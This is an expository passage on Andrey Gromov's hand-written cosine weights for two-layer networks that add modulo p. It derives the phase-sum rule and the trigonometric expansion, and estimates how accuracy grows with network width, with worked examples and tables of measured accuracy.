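# Hand-specified periodic weights that solve modular addition in two-layer MLPs

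## What is the task, and what does it mean to write a network's weights by hand?

Modular addition is addition in which counting restarts at 0 when it reaches a number p, called the modulus, so every input and answer lies between 0 and p − 1. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) uses the example of a clock, where p = 12 and five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

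Modular addition doesn't require a neural network, but researchers train networks on it because they can list every possible input and examine the resulting network weight by weight. A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it, and training normally sets them through a long series of small corrections. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (January 2023), the physicist Andrey Gromov instead gave a formula for every weight of a small network, so that it adds modulo p without any training. Each weight is the value of a cosine wave at some point.

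### The task as a table

With p = 5 the whole task fits into 25 cells.

| a + b modulo 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the left, with the first number moved to the end. The table has p² cells, or 9,409 for p = 97, a common choice in the experiments. Researchers train a network on some of the cells and test it on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare this to filling in a Sudoku.

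The networks here receive the numbers as unrelated symbols, like the digits in a Sudoku, with nothing to indicate that 3 comes after 2. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo a prime p has the same table as addition modulo p − 1 once the symbols are renamed, so the two tasks are equivalent for such a network. Any circular order in a trained network's weights therefore comes from the pattern of answers, not from the way the numbers were entered.

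### The network

Each number is encoded as a one-hot vector of length p, with a 1 at the position of the number and 0 everywhere else, which removes the numbers' order. For p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Gromov's network takes the vectors for a and b joined end to end, so it has 2p inputs. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) calls the combined vector "two-hot".

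The inputs feed into N hidden neurons, where N is the width of the network. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and squares the total, which is the quadratic activation. The network has no biases (constants added to the totals). It has p outputs, one for each candidate answer. Each output, called a logit, is a weighted sum of the N squared totals, and the network predicts the candidate with the highest logit.

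The one-hot encoding makes the first layer very simple. A hidden neuron multiplies 2p inputs by 2p weights, but all except two of those inputs are 0, and the remaining two are 1. What survives is one weight for a and one weight for b. The neuron has in effect looked up two numbers in two lists and added them. A third list holds the weights with which the neuron feeds into the p logits. So a hidden neuron is nothing but three lists of p numbers: u over the first input, v over the second input and w over the answers. The whole network is one line:

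logit of c = the sum, over all N neurons, of w(c) · (u(a) + v(b))²

Gromov also divides by a constant that depends on p and N, which doesn't change any predictions. Each of the N neurons has three lists of p weights, so the network has 3Np weights in total, or 145,500 for p = 97 and N = 500.

Suppose p = 5, a neuron's three lists are all 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, and the inputs are 1 and 3. The neuron looks up 0.31 and −0.81, adds them to get −0.50, and squares that to get 0.25. It then multiplies its third list by 0.25 and adds the results to the logits: 0.25 for the answer 0, about 0.08 for 1 and 4, and about −0.20 for 2 and 3. The right answer is 4, but this neuron adds the most to the logit for 0. Because a single neuron is often wrong, the construction needs many of them, with lists chosen so that their errors cancel and their correct contributions add up.

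Without the squaring, no choice of weights could solve the task. If the neurons passed on their totals unsquared, each logit would be a number that depends on a and c plus a number that depends on b and c. The sum of the correct answer's logit over all p² input pairs would include every combination of a and c exactly once, and likewise every combination of b and c. The same would be true of the logit one place above the correct answer, so the two sums would be equal, and the correct answer could not have the higher logit on every pair. Squaring avoids this problem because (u + v)² contains the product 2uv, which depends on both inputs jointly.

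Other nonlinear activations also supply such a joint term. Many later experiments use ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones by 0. Gromov chose the square because it lets one work out the logits with school trigonometry. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with shared input weights, where u and v are the same list, so each neuron has two lists instead of three. Unlike Gromov's neurons, these cannot treat the two inputs differently.

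Writing a network's weights by hand means computing them from a formula, with no training examples and no corrections. A person does not pick each number, though. Gromov's formulas leave some quantities free, and a random number generator supplies those. A trained network of the same shape also starts from random numbers, but they follow no formula, and gradient descent adjusts them through repeated small changes that lower the error on the training examples.

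### Frequency and phase

The list 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 in the example holds the heights of a cosine wave at five evenly spaced points. Every list in Gromov's construction has this form. At position j, where j runs from 0 to p − 1, the entry is

cos(2πkj/p + φ)

The frequency k is the number of full periods the wave completes as j goes through the list once. The phase φ shifts the wave sideways. With k = 1 and φ = 0, the five-point list is the one above. With k = 2, it becomes 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, which has the same values in a different order. With k = 1 and a phase of 72 degrees, a fifth of a full turn, it becomes 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1, which is the original list moved one place to the left. If the phase is not a multiple of 72 degrees, the values come from points on the wave between the original ones.

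Two frequencies can describe the same list of weights. On five points, cosines with k = 2 and k = 3 and phase 0 take the same values, because the two waves differ only between the points, where there are no weights. In general, k and p − k describe the same real cosine up to a change of phase. An odd p therefore has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies besides k = 0, which gives a constant list. For p = 97, there are 48.

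Cosines suit this task because a cosine with a whole-number frequency has the same value at j and j + p, so it repeats exactly where the modular addition table does. One-hot inputs also make cosines easy to implement. If the network received the number 3 as an ordinary quantity, it would have to compute a cosine from it. With one-hot inputs, the first layer can hold any function on the numbers 0 to p − 1 by listing its values as weights, as Nanda and Lieberum explain in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022).

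Writing a wave into a list is easy. Finding the waves in a list that came out of training takes a tool, and that tool is the discrete Fourier transform (DFT). It rests on the fact that, for odd p, any list of p numbers is the sum of a constant and (p − 1)/2 cosines, one for each frequency, each with its own height and phase. The DFT finds those heights and phases. For a given frequency k, multiply the list entry by entry with cos(2πkj/p) and add up the products to get a number C. Do the same with sin(2πkj/p) to get a number S. Then

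height = (2/p) · √(C² + S²)

and the phase is the direction of the point with coordinates (C, −S), measured as an angle from the horizontal axis. He and colleagues read the heights and phases of their neurons off in this way.

We can check the DFT on the shifted list 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1. At frequency 1, the sums are C = 0.77 and S = −2.38, which give a height of 1 and a phase of 72 degrees. At frequency 2, both sums are 0. The DFT has therefore recovered the frequency, height and phase used to build the list. It loses no information because it describes the same p numbers in different coordinates. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* compares this change of coordinates to a rotation of the input space.

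The DFT finds a tallest wave in any list of numbers, even pure noise, so every trained neuron has a "dominant frequency" and a phase. Their significance depends on how far the tallest wave stands above the others, which researchers measure with several scores.

### Grokking, and where the construction came from

The formulas came from work on a puzzle about training. Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables like the one above. In their most striking run, they trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training examples was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the unseen cells barely rose for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach that level. They named this delayed rise grokking. The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network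 to generalize. With more data, the two accuracies rose together.

In the same paper, Power and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers lay along a closed loop, and each step around the loop added 8.

In August 2022 Nanda and Lieberum worked out what the loop was for. They analysed a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 and found that it turned its inputs into cosines and sines at a few frequencies, then combined them using the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. The full paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), describes the procedure as rotation, where each number stands for a turn about a circle and adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. It also found that this mechanism forms gradually, before accuracy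 on unseen cells jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking as a shift from a memorising solution to a generalising one that had been developing unnoticed.

A transformer is hard to describe with exact formulas, though, because it has attention layers, learned encodings of its inputs and several places where nonlinear steps interact. Gromov removed all of that and kept only the two layers described above. The smaller network was simple enough for its weights to have a closed formula, and it still grokked, even under plain gradient descent without weight decay (the steady shrinking of weights), which many earlier experiments had relied on. The formula also works for any rule that adds a function of a to a function of b. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but Doshi and others later supplied one, according to *Gradient Flow Through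 Diagram Expansions* (2026).

Handwritten weights are relevant to grokking because they have been proposed as the weights a trained network reaches when it groks. A network with handwritten weights does not grok, because its weights don't change over time.

### Three claims to keep apart

That proposal is easily confused with two other claims, though all three need different kinds of evidence. Gromov's abstract for a talk at the March 2023 meeting of the American Physical Society, *A simple model for Grokking modular arithmetic*, combines them in one sentence: there are formulas that solve the problem, gradient descent finds these weights, and this "thereby" makes the learned algorithm completely interpretable.

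One can show that such weights exist without training a network, either by proof or by setting the weights and testing all p² input pairs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses the same kind of cosine lists with ReLU in place of the square, and proves that the chance of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the width grows. Existence results differ in strength. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* credits Gromov with weights that work in the limit of infinite width, and Swaroop with weights that work once the hidden layer is large enough. A network that is exactly right at a known, finite width would be a stronger result than either.

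Whether training finds weights like these has to be measured, and the answer can depend on the activation, the training method and the amount of data. Their existence is no reason to expect that training will find them, since weights that merely memorise the training cells also exist, and a grokking run reaches those first. Pearce and colleagues could not get their ReLU network to generalise at all until they split one of its weight tables into a product of two. The answer also depends on how similar the weights must be. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, call trained weights "qualitatively similar" to the formula, a description that doesn't specify how close the waves are to sinusoids or how well the phases fit.

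Finding waves in a trained network's weights doesn't prove that the network works because of them. Testing that causal claim requires changing the network and measuring its accuracy. Nanda and colleagues did this with their transformer. Deleting the few frequencies it relied on reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved it. Swaroop's experiments with deliberately wrong training labels show why such tests matter, because a network can contain the wave pattern and still fail. Some of those networks were right on only 0.40% of unseen pairs, although ideal waves built from the frequencies and phases in their weights were right on 95.8%.

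## What are the weights, and why do they compute the sum?

### The formulas

Each neuron in Gromov's network has one frequency k, which its three lists share, and a separate phase for each list. With α as the phase over the first input, β as the phase over the second input and γ as the output phase, the lists are

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + α)

v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + β)

w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + γ)

The phase-sum rule ties the three phases together:

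γ = α + β

Gromov draws α and β independently and uniformly over the full circle for every neuron, and the rule then fixes γ. For p = 97 and N = 500, all 145,500 weights follow from 1,000 random phases.

The frequencies are assigned deterministically, with neuron k given frequency k for k from 1 to N. Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine up to a change of phase, so those between p/2 and p repeat the lower ones. When p = 97, for example, neuron 96 is a frequency-1 neuron with the signs of its three phases reversed, and it still satisfies the phase-sum rule. Neuron 97 has constant lists, so it adds the same amount to every logit and doesn't affect the prediction. Neuron 98 starts again at frequency 1. For odd p, each round of p neurons therefore contains every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 twice and frequency 0 once.

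This numbering is only a convenience. Doshi and colleagues assign the frequencies in a random order, which changes nothing because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Swaroop drew the frequencies uniformly at random and got the same results as with the fixed numbering.

### One neuron, nine terms

To see what a neuron does with the inputs a and b, write x for the angle 2πka/p + α, y for 2πkb/p + β and z for 2πkc/p + γ. The neuron adds cos x and cos y, squares the total and multiplies it by cos z. The square is the sum of cos²x, cos²y and 2 cos x cos y. School trigonometry turns cos²x into ½ + ½ cos 2x, and 2 cos x cos y into cos(x + y) + cos(x − y), so

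(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The angle x + y contains a + b, so the hidden neuron has already added the two inputs as angles on a circle, where a full turn returns to 0. But the neuron's output is a single number that also includes terms in a − b, 2a and 2b, and a constant.

Multiplying by cos z compares each of these terms with the candidate answer c. Each product of two cosines becomes a sum of two cosines, since cos A cos z = ½ cos(A − z) + ½ cos(A + z), and the constant 1 becomes cos z, which gives nine terms in total. Each row of the table represents its coefficient times cos(2πk · combination / p + phase).

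| Combination | Coefficient | Phase | Phase when γ = α + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | α + β − γ | 0 |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | α + β + γ | 2α + 2β |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | α − β − γ | −2β |
| a − b + c | 1/2 | α − β + γ | 2α |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | 2α − γ | α − β |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 2α + γ | 3α + β |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | 2β − γ | β − α |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | 2β + γ | α + 3β |
| c | 1 | γ | α + β |

The coefficients add up to 4, which matches the neuron's output of (1 + 1)² · 1 = 4 when all three cosines equal 1.

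Under the phase-sum rule, the signal term, ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), is the only one without a leftover phase. At the correct answer, a + b − c is 0 or p, so the signal term equals ½ whatever the neuron's frequency and phases. The other eight are the unwanted terms. The largest, the term in c alone, has twice the signal term's coefficient. It doesn't depend on a or b, so it favours the same answers for every input pair.

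This table corrects some misprints in the published expansions. Gromov's attaches the first input's phase to the two terms in 2b, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a follow-up that Gromov co-wrote, has α instead of β in the leftover phase of the a − b − c term. The misprints don't affect the argument, which holds as long as some random phase remains in each unwanted term.

### Adding up the frequencies

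A single frequency can pick out the right answer, but only by a small margin. For p = 97 and k = 1, the cosine in the signal term is 1 at the right answer and 0.998 at the answers on either side. For k = 8, the cosine is 0.998 at the answers 12 places away on either side, because 8 × 12 = 96 is one short of 97. The cosine is largest at the right answer for every frequency, but the near misses fall in different places, so adding the frequencies together makes the total clearly larger at the right answer than at any other.

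With p = 5 the sum is short enough to write out. For the inputs 3 and 4, the right answer is 2, since 7 is 2 more than 5. There are two nonzero frequencies, and their cosines cos(2πk(7 − c)/5) take these values:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

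At the answer 2 both waves are at their peak. At every other answer they add up to exactly −½.

The same thing happens for any p. Write s for a + b − c and add up cos(2πks/p) over all k from 0 to p − 1. If s is a multiple of p, each of the p cosines is 1 and the total is p. If it isn't, the angles 2πks/p are spaced evenly around the circle (when s and p share a factor, they go over the same points several times). A cosine is the horizontal position of a point on the circle, and the horizontal positions of evenly spaced points add up to 0. So the total is p at the right answer and 0 everywhere else, and dividing by p gives

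(1/p) · the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over k = 0, …, p − 1 = 1 if c is the right answer, and 0 if not

The right-hand side, read over all c, is the one-hot vector of the correct answer. Physicists call this a delta function, and it is modular because adding a multiple of p to its input doesn't change its value. The −½ in the example comes from counting each frequency once and leaving out k = 0. In the full sum, k = 0 contributes 1, and k and p − k contribute equal amounts. For odd p, the (p − 1)/2 different nonzero frequencies therefore add up to (p − 1)/2 at the correct answer and (0 − 1)/2 = −½ elsewhere. For p = 97, these sums are 48 and −½. None of this requires p to be prime.

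Gromov's numbering produces this sum automatically, with one full copy for every p neurons. If N is not a multiple of p, the last round is incomplete and adds a small error. With p = 97 and N = 500, five complete rounds use 485 neurons and leave 15 over. The 500 cosines then add up to 500 at the right answer and to about 12.5 at its two neighbours, where complete rounds alone would give 0. The error doesn't grow with the network's width, because there are always fewer than p leftover neurons.

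One frequency would be enough if nothing else disturbed the logits, but using every frequency gives the widest gap between the right answer and the others. He et al. found this by comparing networks of equal width with shared input weights. The gap was largest when the neurons covered all frequencies, with evenly distributed phases. A theorem by Morwani et al., restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also supports this choice. It defines the margin as the gap between the right answer's logit and the best wrong one, at the input pair where that gap is smallest. Suppose a quadratic network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons and the largest margin possible for weights of limited overall size. Then every neuron consists of three cosines of equal height and a single frequency, its phases obey the phase-sum rule, and every nonzero frequency occurs in at least one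 neuron. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the form of Gromov's formulas, although He et al. point out that it measures the size of the weights in a non-standard way, so it doesn't by itself describe ordinary training.

### What a single neuron contributes

Take the same task, p = 5 with inputs 3 and 4, and a neuron with frequency 1 and input phases of 0 and 90 degrees. The phase-sum rule sets its output phase to 90 degrees. One step along a list is a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, so

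u(3) = cos(216°) = −0.81

v(4) = cos(288° + 90°) = cos(18°) = 0.95

The total is 0.14, and its square is 0.020. The output list cos(72° · c + 90°) has the values 0, −0.95, −0.59, 0.59 and 0.95. The neuron therefore adds 0 to the logit for the answer 0, −0.019 for 1, −0.012 for 2, 0.012 for 3 and 0.019 for 4. It raises the logit of a wrong answer, 4, the most and lowers the logit of the right answer, 2.

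At the answer 2, this neuron's signal term is +0.50, as it is for every neuron, but its eight unwanted terms happen to cancel it. They sum to −0.51, with −0.59 from the term in c and about +0.08 from the other seven combined.

Shifting the first input phase by half a turn, to 180 degrees, also shifts the output phase by half a turn, to 270 degrees. The two inputs now give 0.81 and 0.95, the square of their total is 3.10, and the neuron adds 1.82 to the right answer. It adds the most, 2.95, to the answer 1, which is wrong. The previous neuron also adds the most to a wrong answer, but a different one.

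He et al. describe the way such neurons combine as majority voting. The comparison is loose, because the network adds scores of very different sizes instead of giving each neuron an equal vote. For these inputs, the second neuron's squared total is more than 150 times the first's.

### Why the unwanted terms fade

The reason for adding many neurons is that the signal term is the same for all neurons of a given frequency, while the unwanted terms vary with the phases. Every leftover phase in the table is a combination of α and β with whole-number coefficients, such as 2α or 3α + β. If α is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, so is any whole-number multiple of it, and adding an independent angle keeps it that way. So each leftover phase is itself uniformly distributed, and the cosine of a uniformly distributed angle averages 0. What remains, averaged over all choices of the two input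 phases, is

average contribution of a neuron to the logit of c = ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For the frequency-1 neuron above, that average is 0.50 for the answer 2, 0.15 for 1 and 3, and −0.40 for 0 and 4. A large group of neurons together shows this pattern, though any single neuron can look completely different.

Gromov describes the two halves of the argument in the language of waves. The signal terms interfere constructively, because all their peaks coincide at the right answer. The unwanted terms interfere destructively, because random phases put their peaks in random places. With N neurons the signal at the right answer is N/2, while the unwanted terms typically grow only like the square root of N, so they never disappear entirely in a network with random phases. (Pearce and colleagues space the phases evenly instead, which can make the cancellation exact.)

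Gromov made the remnants visible by plotting the handwritten network's logit for the answer 6 over all input pairs, with p = 97, and applying a Fourier transform to the plot. The strongest peaks corresponded to the pairs with a + b = 6. Weaker peaks corresponded to 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6, which match the rows 2a − c, 2b − c and a − b − c of the table.

### How tall the waves should be

The cosines so far have amplitude 1. Gromov keeps that amplitude and divides the network's output by 2pN, which makes the logit of the right answer about 1/(4p), or 1/388 for p = 97. Doshi and colleagues instead scale the weights so that the right answer gets a logit of 1 and every other answer gets 0. The scale matters when training with a squared-error loss, which compares the logits directly with the one-hot vector of the answer.

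The required height A follows from the signal term. Multiplying all three lists by A multiplies a neuron's output by A³, because the input total enters squared and the output weight enters once. At the right answer each of the N neurons then contributes A³/2 through its signal term, for a total of A³N/2. Setting this equal to 1 gives

A = (2/N)^(1/3)

For N = 500 the waves have a height of 0.159. Wider networks need smaller weights, since more neurons share the work.

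Doshi and colleagues print the exponent in the formula for the weights as −1/3, which must be a misprint. In their appendix, the factor in front of the expanded sum is 2/N, which equals A³ only if the exponent is +1/3. With −1/3 and N = 500, the amplitude A would be 6.3 and the right answer's logit would be about 62,500 instead of 1. The predictions would be the same, because the factor multiplies every logit equally, but the squared error would be very large.

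*Grokking Modular Polynomials* has a more general formula that confirms the sign. It covers the sum of S numbers, with S input lists per neuron and the power S in place of the square. Raising the total to the power S produces the product of all S input cosines S! times (S! is the number of ways to order S things, so 2 for S = 2 and 6 for S = 3), and splitting the product of S + 1 cosines leaves the signal with a factor of 1/2^S. Each neuron's signal term therefore has the coefficient S!/2^S, and the height has to be

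A = (2^S / (N · S!))^(1/(S + 1))

For S = 2 this is (2/N)^(1/3) again. The same paper nevertheless repeats the exponent −1/3 in its formula for multiplication.

### What happens when the phases are wrong

Periodic weights alone are not enough for the network to add. If the output phase is drawn at random, independently of the input phases, the signal term keeps the leftover phase α + β − γ and averages to 0 like all the other terms. The network then does no better than guessing, even though its weights are still perfect cosines with matching frequencies.

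Small departures from the rule weaken the signal only slightly, though. Suppose each neuron's output phase differs from α + β by some angle, as often in one direction as in the other. The averaged signal is then multiplied by the average cosine of that angle. An error of 10 degrees reduces the signal by 1.5%, an error of 60 degrees halves it, and an error of 90 degrees eliminates it. This tolerance is relevant to trained networks, whose phases fit the rule only approximately.

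The phase-sum rule is one of several possible rules, and the choice of rule determines what the network computes. In the table's third column, setting γ = α − β removes the phase from only the a − b − c term, so the network subtracts instead of adding. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that networks trained on subtraction approximately satisfy this relation. Setting γ = 2α would make the network double the first input regardless of the second. In each case, only the shift of the output wave changes, while the frequencies and input lists stay the same.

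Setting all phases to zero satisfies the phase-sum rule, since 0 = 0 + 0, but it fails completely. None of the nine terms has a phase that would make it average out, so each produces a peak. For p = 5 and inputs 3 and 4, after dividing by the number of neurons in a full round, the answer 0 scores 1 and the other four answers score 0.75. The correct answer, 2, gets ½ from the signal term and ¼ from the 2b + c term, and the other three nonzero answers get the same total from different terms.

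This failure doesn't depend on the example. A squared total is never negative, and with zero phases every output wave peaks at c = 0, so each neuron adds at least as much to the logit for 0 as to any other. For odd p, the network therefore predicts 0 for every pair of inputs. It is right only on the p pairs that add up to 0 mod p, which is about 1% of the table at p = 97. Adding more neurons doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each of them.

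The network with shared input weights, which He and colleagues study, lies between these extremes. Here α and β are the same random phase, and γ is twice that phase. Most unwanted terms still average out, but the terms in 2a − c and 2b − c survive because their leftover phases, α − β and β − α, are zero. These terms produce false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at a + b. For the inputs 3 and 4 modulo 5, the false peaks are at 1 and 3. He and colleagues call the result a flawed indicator function. It still gives the right prediction for odd p, because the false peaks coincide only when a = b, and then they fall on the right answer. Drawing α and β independently, as Gromov does, removes the false peaks from the average.

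### The same argument with complex numbers

Much of the bookkeeping comes from using real weights. Gromov also gives a version with complex weights, which makes the idea easier to see. A complex number of length 1 is an arrow from the centre of a circle to its edge. Its usual notation is e^(iθ), where θ is the angle of the arrow, and multiplying two such numbers adds their angles. The lists become

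u(a) = e^(i(2πka/p + α)), v(b) = e^(i(2πkb/p + β)), w(c) = e^(−i(2πkc/p + γ))

Squaring u + v gives u² + v² + 2uv. The product uv has the angle 2πk(a + b)/p + α + β, so it contains the sum of the inputs directly. Multiplying by w(c) subtracts the angle of the candidate answer, and three terms result instead of nine:

- 2a − c, with coefficient 1 and leftover phase 2α − γ
- 2b − c, with coefficient 1 and leftover phase 2β − γ
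- a + b − c, with coefficient 2 and leftover phase α + β − γ

The phase-sum rule again removes the phase only from the a + b − c term, and this time that term, the signal, is the largest. The six missing terms appear in the real version because a real cosine is the average of two complex exponentials rotating in opposite directions. Multiplying real cosines mixes these directions, which produces terms containing a − b and + c.

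Complex numbers also show why waves suit this task. Each step along the list u turns the arrow by the same angle, so shifting the whole list around in a circle only multiplies it by a constant. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from this property. Each row of the addition table is a shifted copy of the one above, and the complex waves with whole-number frequencies are the only lists that every such shift simply multiplies by a constant.

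### From addition to f₁(a) + f₂(b)

Gromov's derivation uses a and b only as positions on a wave, so it still holds if one replaces them with other whole numbers. Let f₁ and f₂ be any two functions on the numbers 0 to p − 1. A network that computes f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo p has the input lists

u(a) = cos(2πk f₁(a)/p + α)

v(b) = cos(2πk f₂(b)/p + β)

and the same output list as before. Position a of the new list simply holds the weight that the addition network has at position f₁(a), so the old weights are put in a new order. If f₁ takes some values more than once, some weights appear repeatedly and others drop out.

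To compute a² + b² modulo 5, a neuron gives each input the weight that an addition neuron gives its square. An addition neuron with frequency 1 and a phase of 72 degrees has the weights 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 and 1 for the inputs 0 to 4. The squares of these inputs modulo 5 are 0, 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the new weights are 0.31, −0.81, 1, 1 and −0.81. They no longer look like a single wave, although the neuron works in the same way. Gromov reports that the handwritten network for a² + b² reaches 100% accuracy.

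The output list allows a similar change. To compute F(f₁(a) + f₂(b)) for an invertible function F, the weight at position F⁻¹(c) of the output list moves to position c. Squaring is not invertible modulo an odd prime, because every nonzero square has two square roots. Gromov's formula for (a + b)² uses only one of them, so the handwritten network gets about half the pairs right. Adding the waves for both roots in the output list would correct the other half, but it would also introduce more unwanted terms.

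*Grokking Modular Polynomials* handles multiplication by replacing each nonzero number modulo a prime p with an exponent, which turns multiplication into addition modulo p − 1. Modulo 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 4. For 3 times 4, the exponents 3 and 2 add to 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the product is 2¹ = 2, which equals 12 modulo 5. The handwritten multiplication network is therefore an addition network for p − 1 with its lists of weights rearranged according to these exponents. Zero has no such exponent, so an extra neuron handles it.

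## How many hidden neurons do random phases need?

The accuracy of a network with random phases depends on how much of the unwanted terms remains relative to the signal. We can calculate both from the table of nine terms.

### Signal and noise

As a single neuron's two input phases vary, its signal term at the right answer is always ½. Each of the other eight terms is a cosine with a uniformly distributed phase, so its mean is 0 and its variance is half the square of its coefficient. The term in c alone has coefficient 1 and variance 1/2. The three terms with coefficient 1/2 have variance 1/8 each, and the four with coefficient 1/4 have variance 1/32 each. These eight variances add up to 1.

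This sum needs one correction. The leftover phases of the terms in 2a − c and 2b − c are α − β and β − α, so these two terms rise and fall together, while all other pairs are uncorrelated. Including that pair gives

variance of a neuron's contribution to the logit of c = 1 + (1/16) · cos(4πk(a + b − c)/p)

At the right answer, the cosine is 1 and the variance is 17/16. At a wrong answer, the variance is between 15/16 and 17/16, and is typically about 1.

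Each neuron's phase is independent of the others, so both the averages and the variances of the neurons' contributions add. With N neurons, the right answer's logit has an average of N/2 and a standard deviation of about √N. That is 50 ± 10 for N = 100 and 200 ± 20 for N = 400, so quadrupling the width doubles the ratio of the average to the standard deviation.

### Low error and high accuracy

Multiplying every logit by 2/N makes the right logit 1 and the others 0 on average, and the noise becomes 2/√N. This agrees with Doshi and colleagues, who state in a footnote that the formula becomes exact only at large N, with corrections of order 1/√N.

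At N = 500, the width used in most of the experiments, the noise in each logit is about 0.09, compared with a signal of 1. This noise is present in all p logits, and the squared error summed over them averages 4p/N, which is 0.78 for p = 97. A network that outputs 0 for everything has a squared error of 1, so by this measure the handwritten network is hardly better, although it gets essentially every answer right. Shrinking all its outputs by a common factor would lower the error to 0.44 without changing any prediction. Without this scaling, the network would need 38,800 neurons to bring the error down to 0.01.

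Gromov describes the solution as approximate, meaning that a greater width can bring the test loss arbitrarily close to 0. Accuracy is much easier to achieve and needs only a moderate width, because the right logit only has to be the highest.

### Accuracy at each width

Swaroop built networks from the cosine formulas for p = 97 and measured their accuracy at nine widths, averaging over 40 sets of random phases. The ReLU networks in the last column have the same weights as the quadratic ones.

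| Width N | Quadratic activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.5% | 4.2% |
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 96 | 99.65% | 58.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 192 | 100.00% | 92.2% |
| 256 | 100.00% | 97.9% |
| 384 | 100.00% | 99.87% |
| 512 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

The 100.00% entries are rounded, so if each network was tested on all 9,409 input pairs, the 40 networks could together have made about a dozen errors.

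The signal and noise calculation predicts where the quadratic column should rise. The right logit must exceed 96 others, and the largest of 96 noise values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The right logit is therefore the largest about half the time when N/2 equals 2.5√N, which happens at N = 25. Swaroop's figures pass 50% between widths 16 and 32.

At larger widths the networks do better than this kind of estimate suggests. If the logits were independent and normally distributed, about 1.5% of the answers would be wrong at N = 96, but Swaroop measured 0.35%. The estimate is too pessimistic because the signal and the noise come from the same squared totals. With x and y again as the angles of the two input cosines, the squared total is

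(cos x + cos y)² = 4 · cos²((x + y)/2) · cos²((x − y)/2)

and the output weight for the right answer is cos(x + y) = 2cos²((x + y)/2) − 1. If the squared total is above 2, half its maximum, then cos²((x + y)/2) must be above ½, and the output weight for the right answer is positive. So a neuron with a large output always raises the right logit, and no neuron can lower it by more than ½. When the right logit comes out unusually low, the neurons' outputs are mostly small, and the wrong logits are then less noisy too.

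### Networks with missing frequencies

The two narrowest networks in the table don't contain every frequency. Swaroop assigned frequencies in order from 0, so the 16-neuron network covers only 15 of the 48 nonzero frequencies and the 32-neuron network covers 31. Networks with 49 or more neurons contain every frequency.

The missing frequencies do little harm at N = 32. The right answer's logit averages 16, the two neighbouring answers average 7.1 each, and no other answer averages more than 2.1. The noise matters more, because its standard deviation is nearly 6. At N = 16, all the frequencies present are low, and the neighbours' average logits are much closer to the right answer's, at 6.8 against 8.

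Leaving out some frequencies makes the signal's peak less sharp but doesn't move it, because every wave is highest at the right answer. Swaroop's networks with randomly drawn frequencies did just as well as the ordered ones, although the random ones with 64 neurons would have lacked about 13 of the 49 frequencies (counting 0) on average.

### The same weights with ReLU

With ReLU in place of the square, the handwritten weights work but need about three times as many neurons. Gromov found by experiment that they also work with other activations at greater widths, though with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, only a very wide network reached 100%. For ReLU, Swaroop calculated that a neuron adds 4/(3π²), or 0.135, to the right logit on average, with a variance of 0.232. The ratio of average to standard deviation is 0.28, compared with 0.49 for the square. For the whole network, this ratio grows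 with the square root of the width, so ReLU needs (0.49/0.28)² ≈ 3 times as many neurons to match the square. The table supports this estimate: 96 ReLU neurons reach 58.5% where 32 quadratic ones reach 61.5%, 192 reach 92.2% where 64 reach 95.6%, and 384 reach 99.87% where 128 reach 99.97%.

### Why the width can grow as slowly as log p

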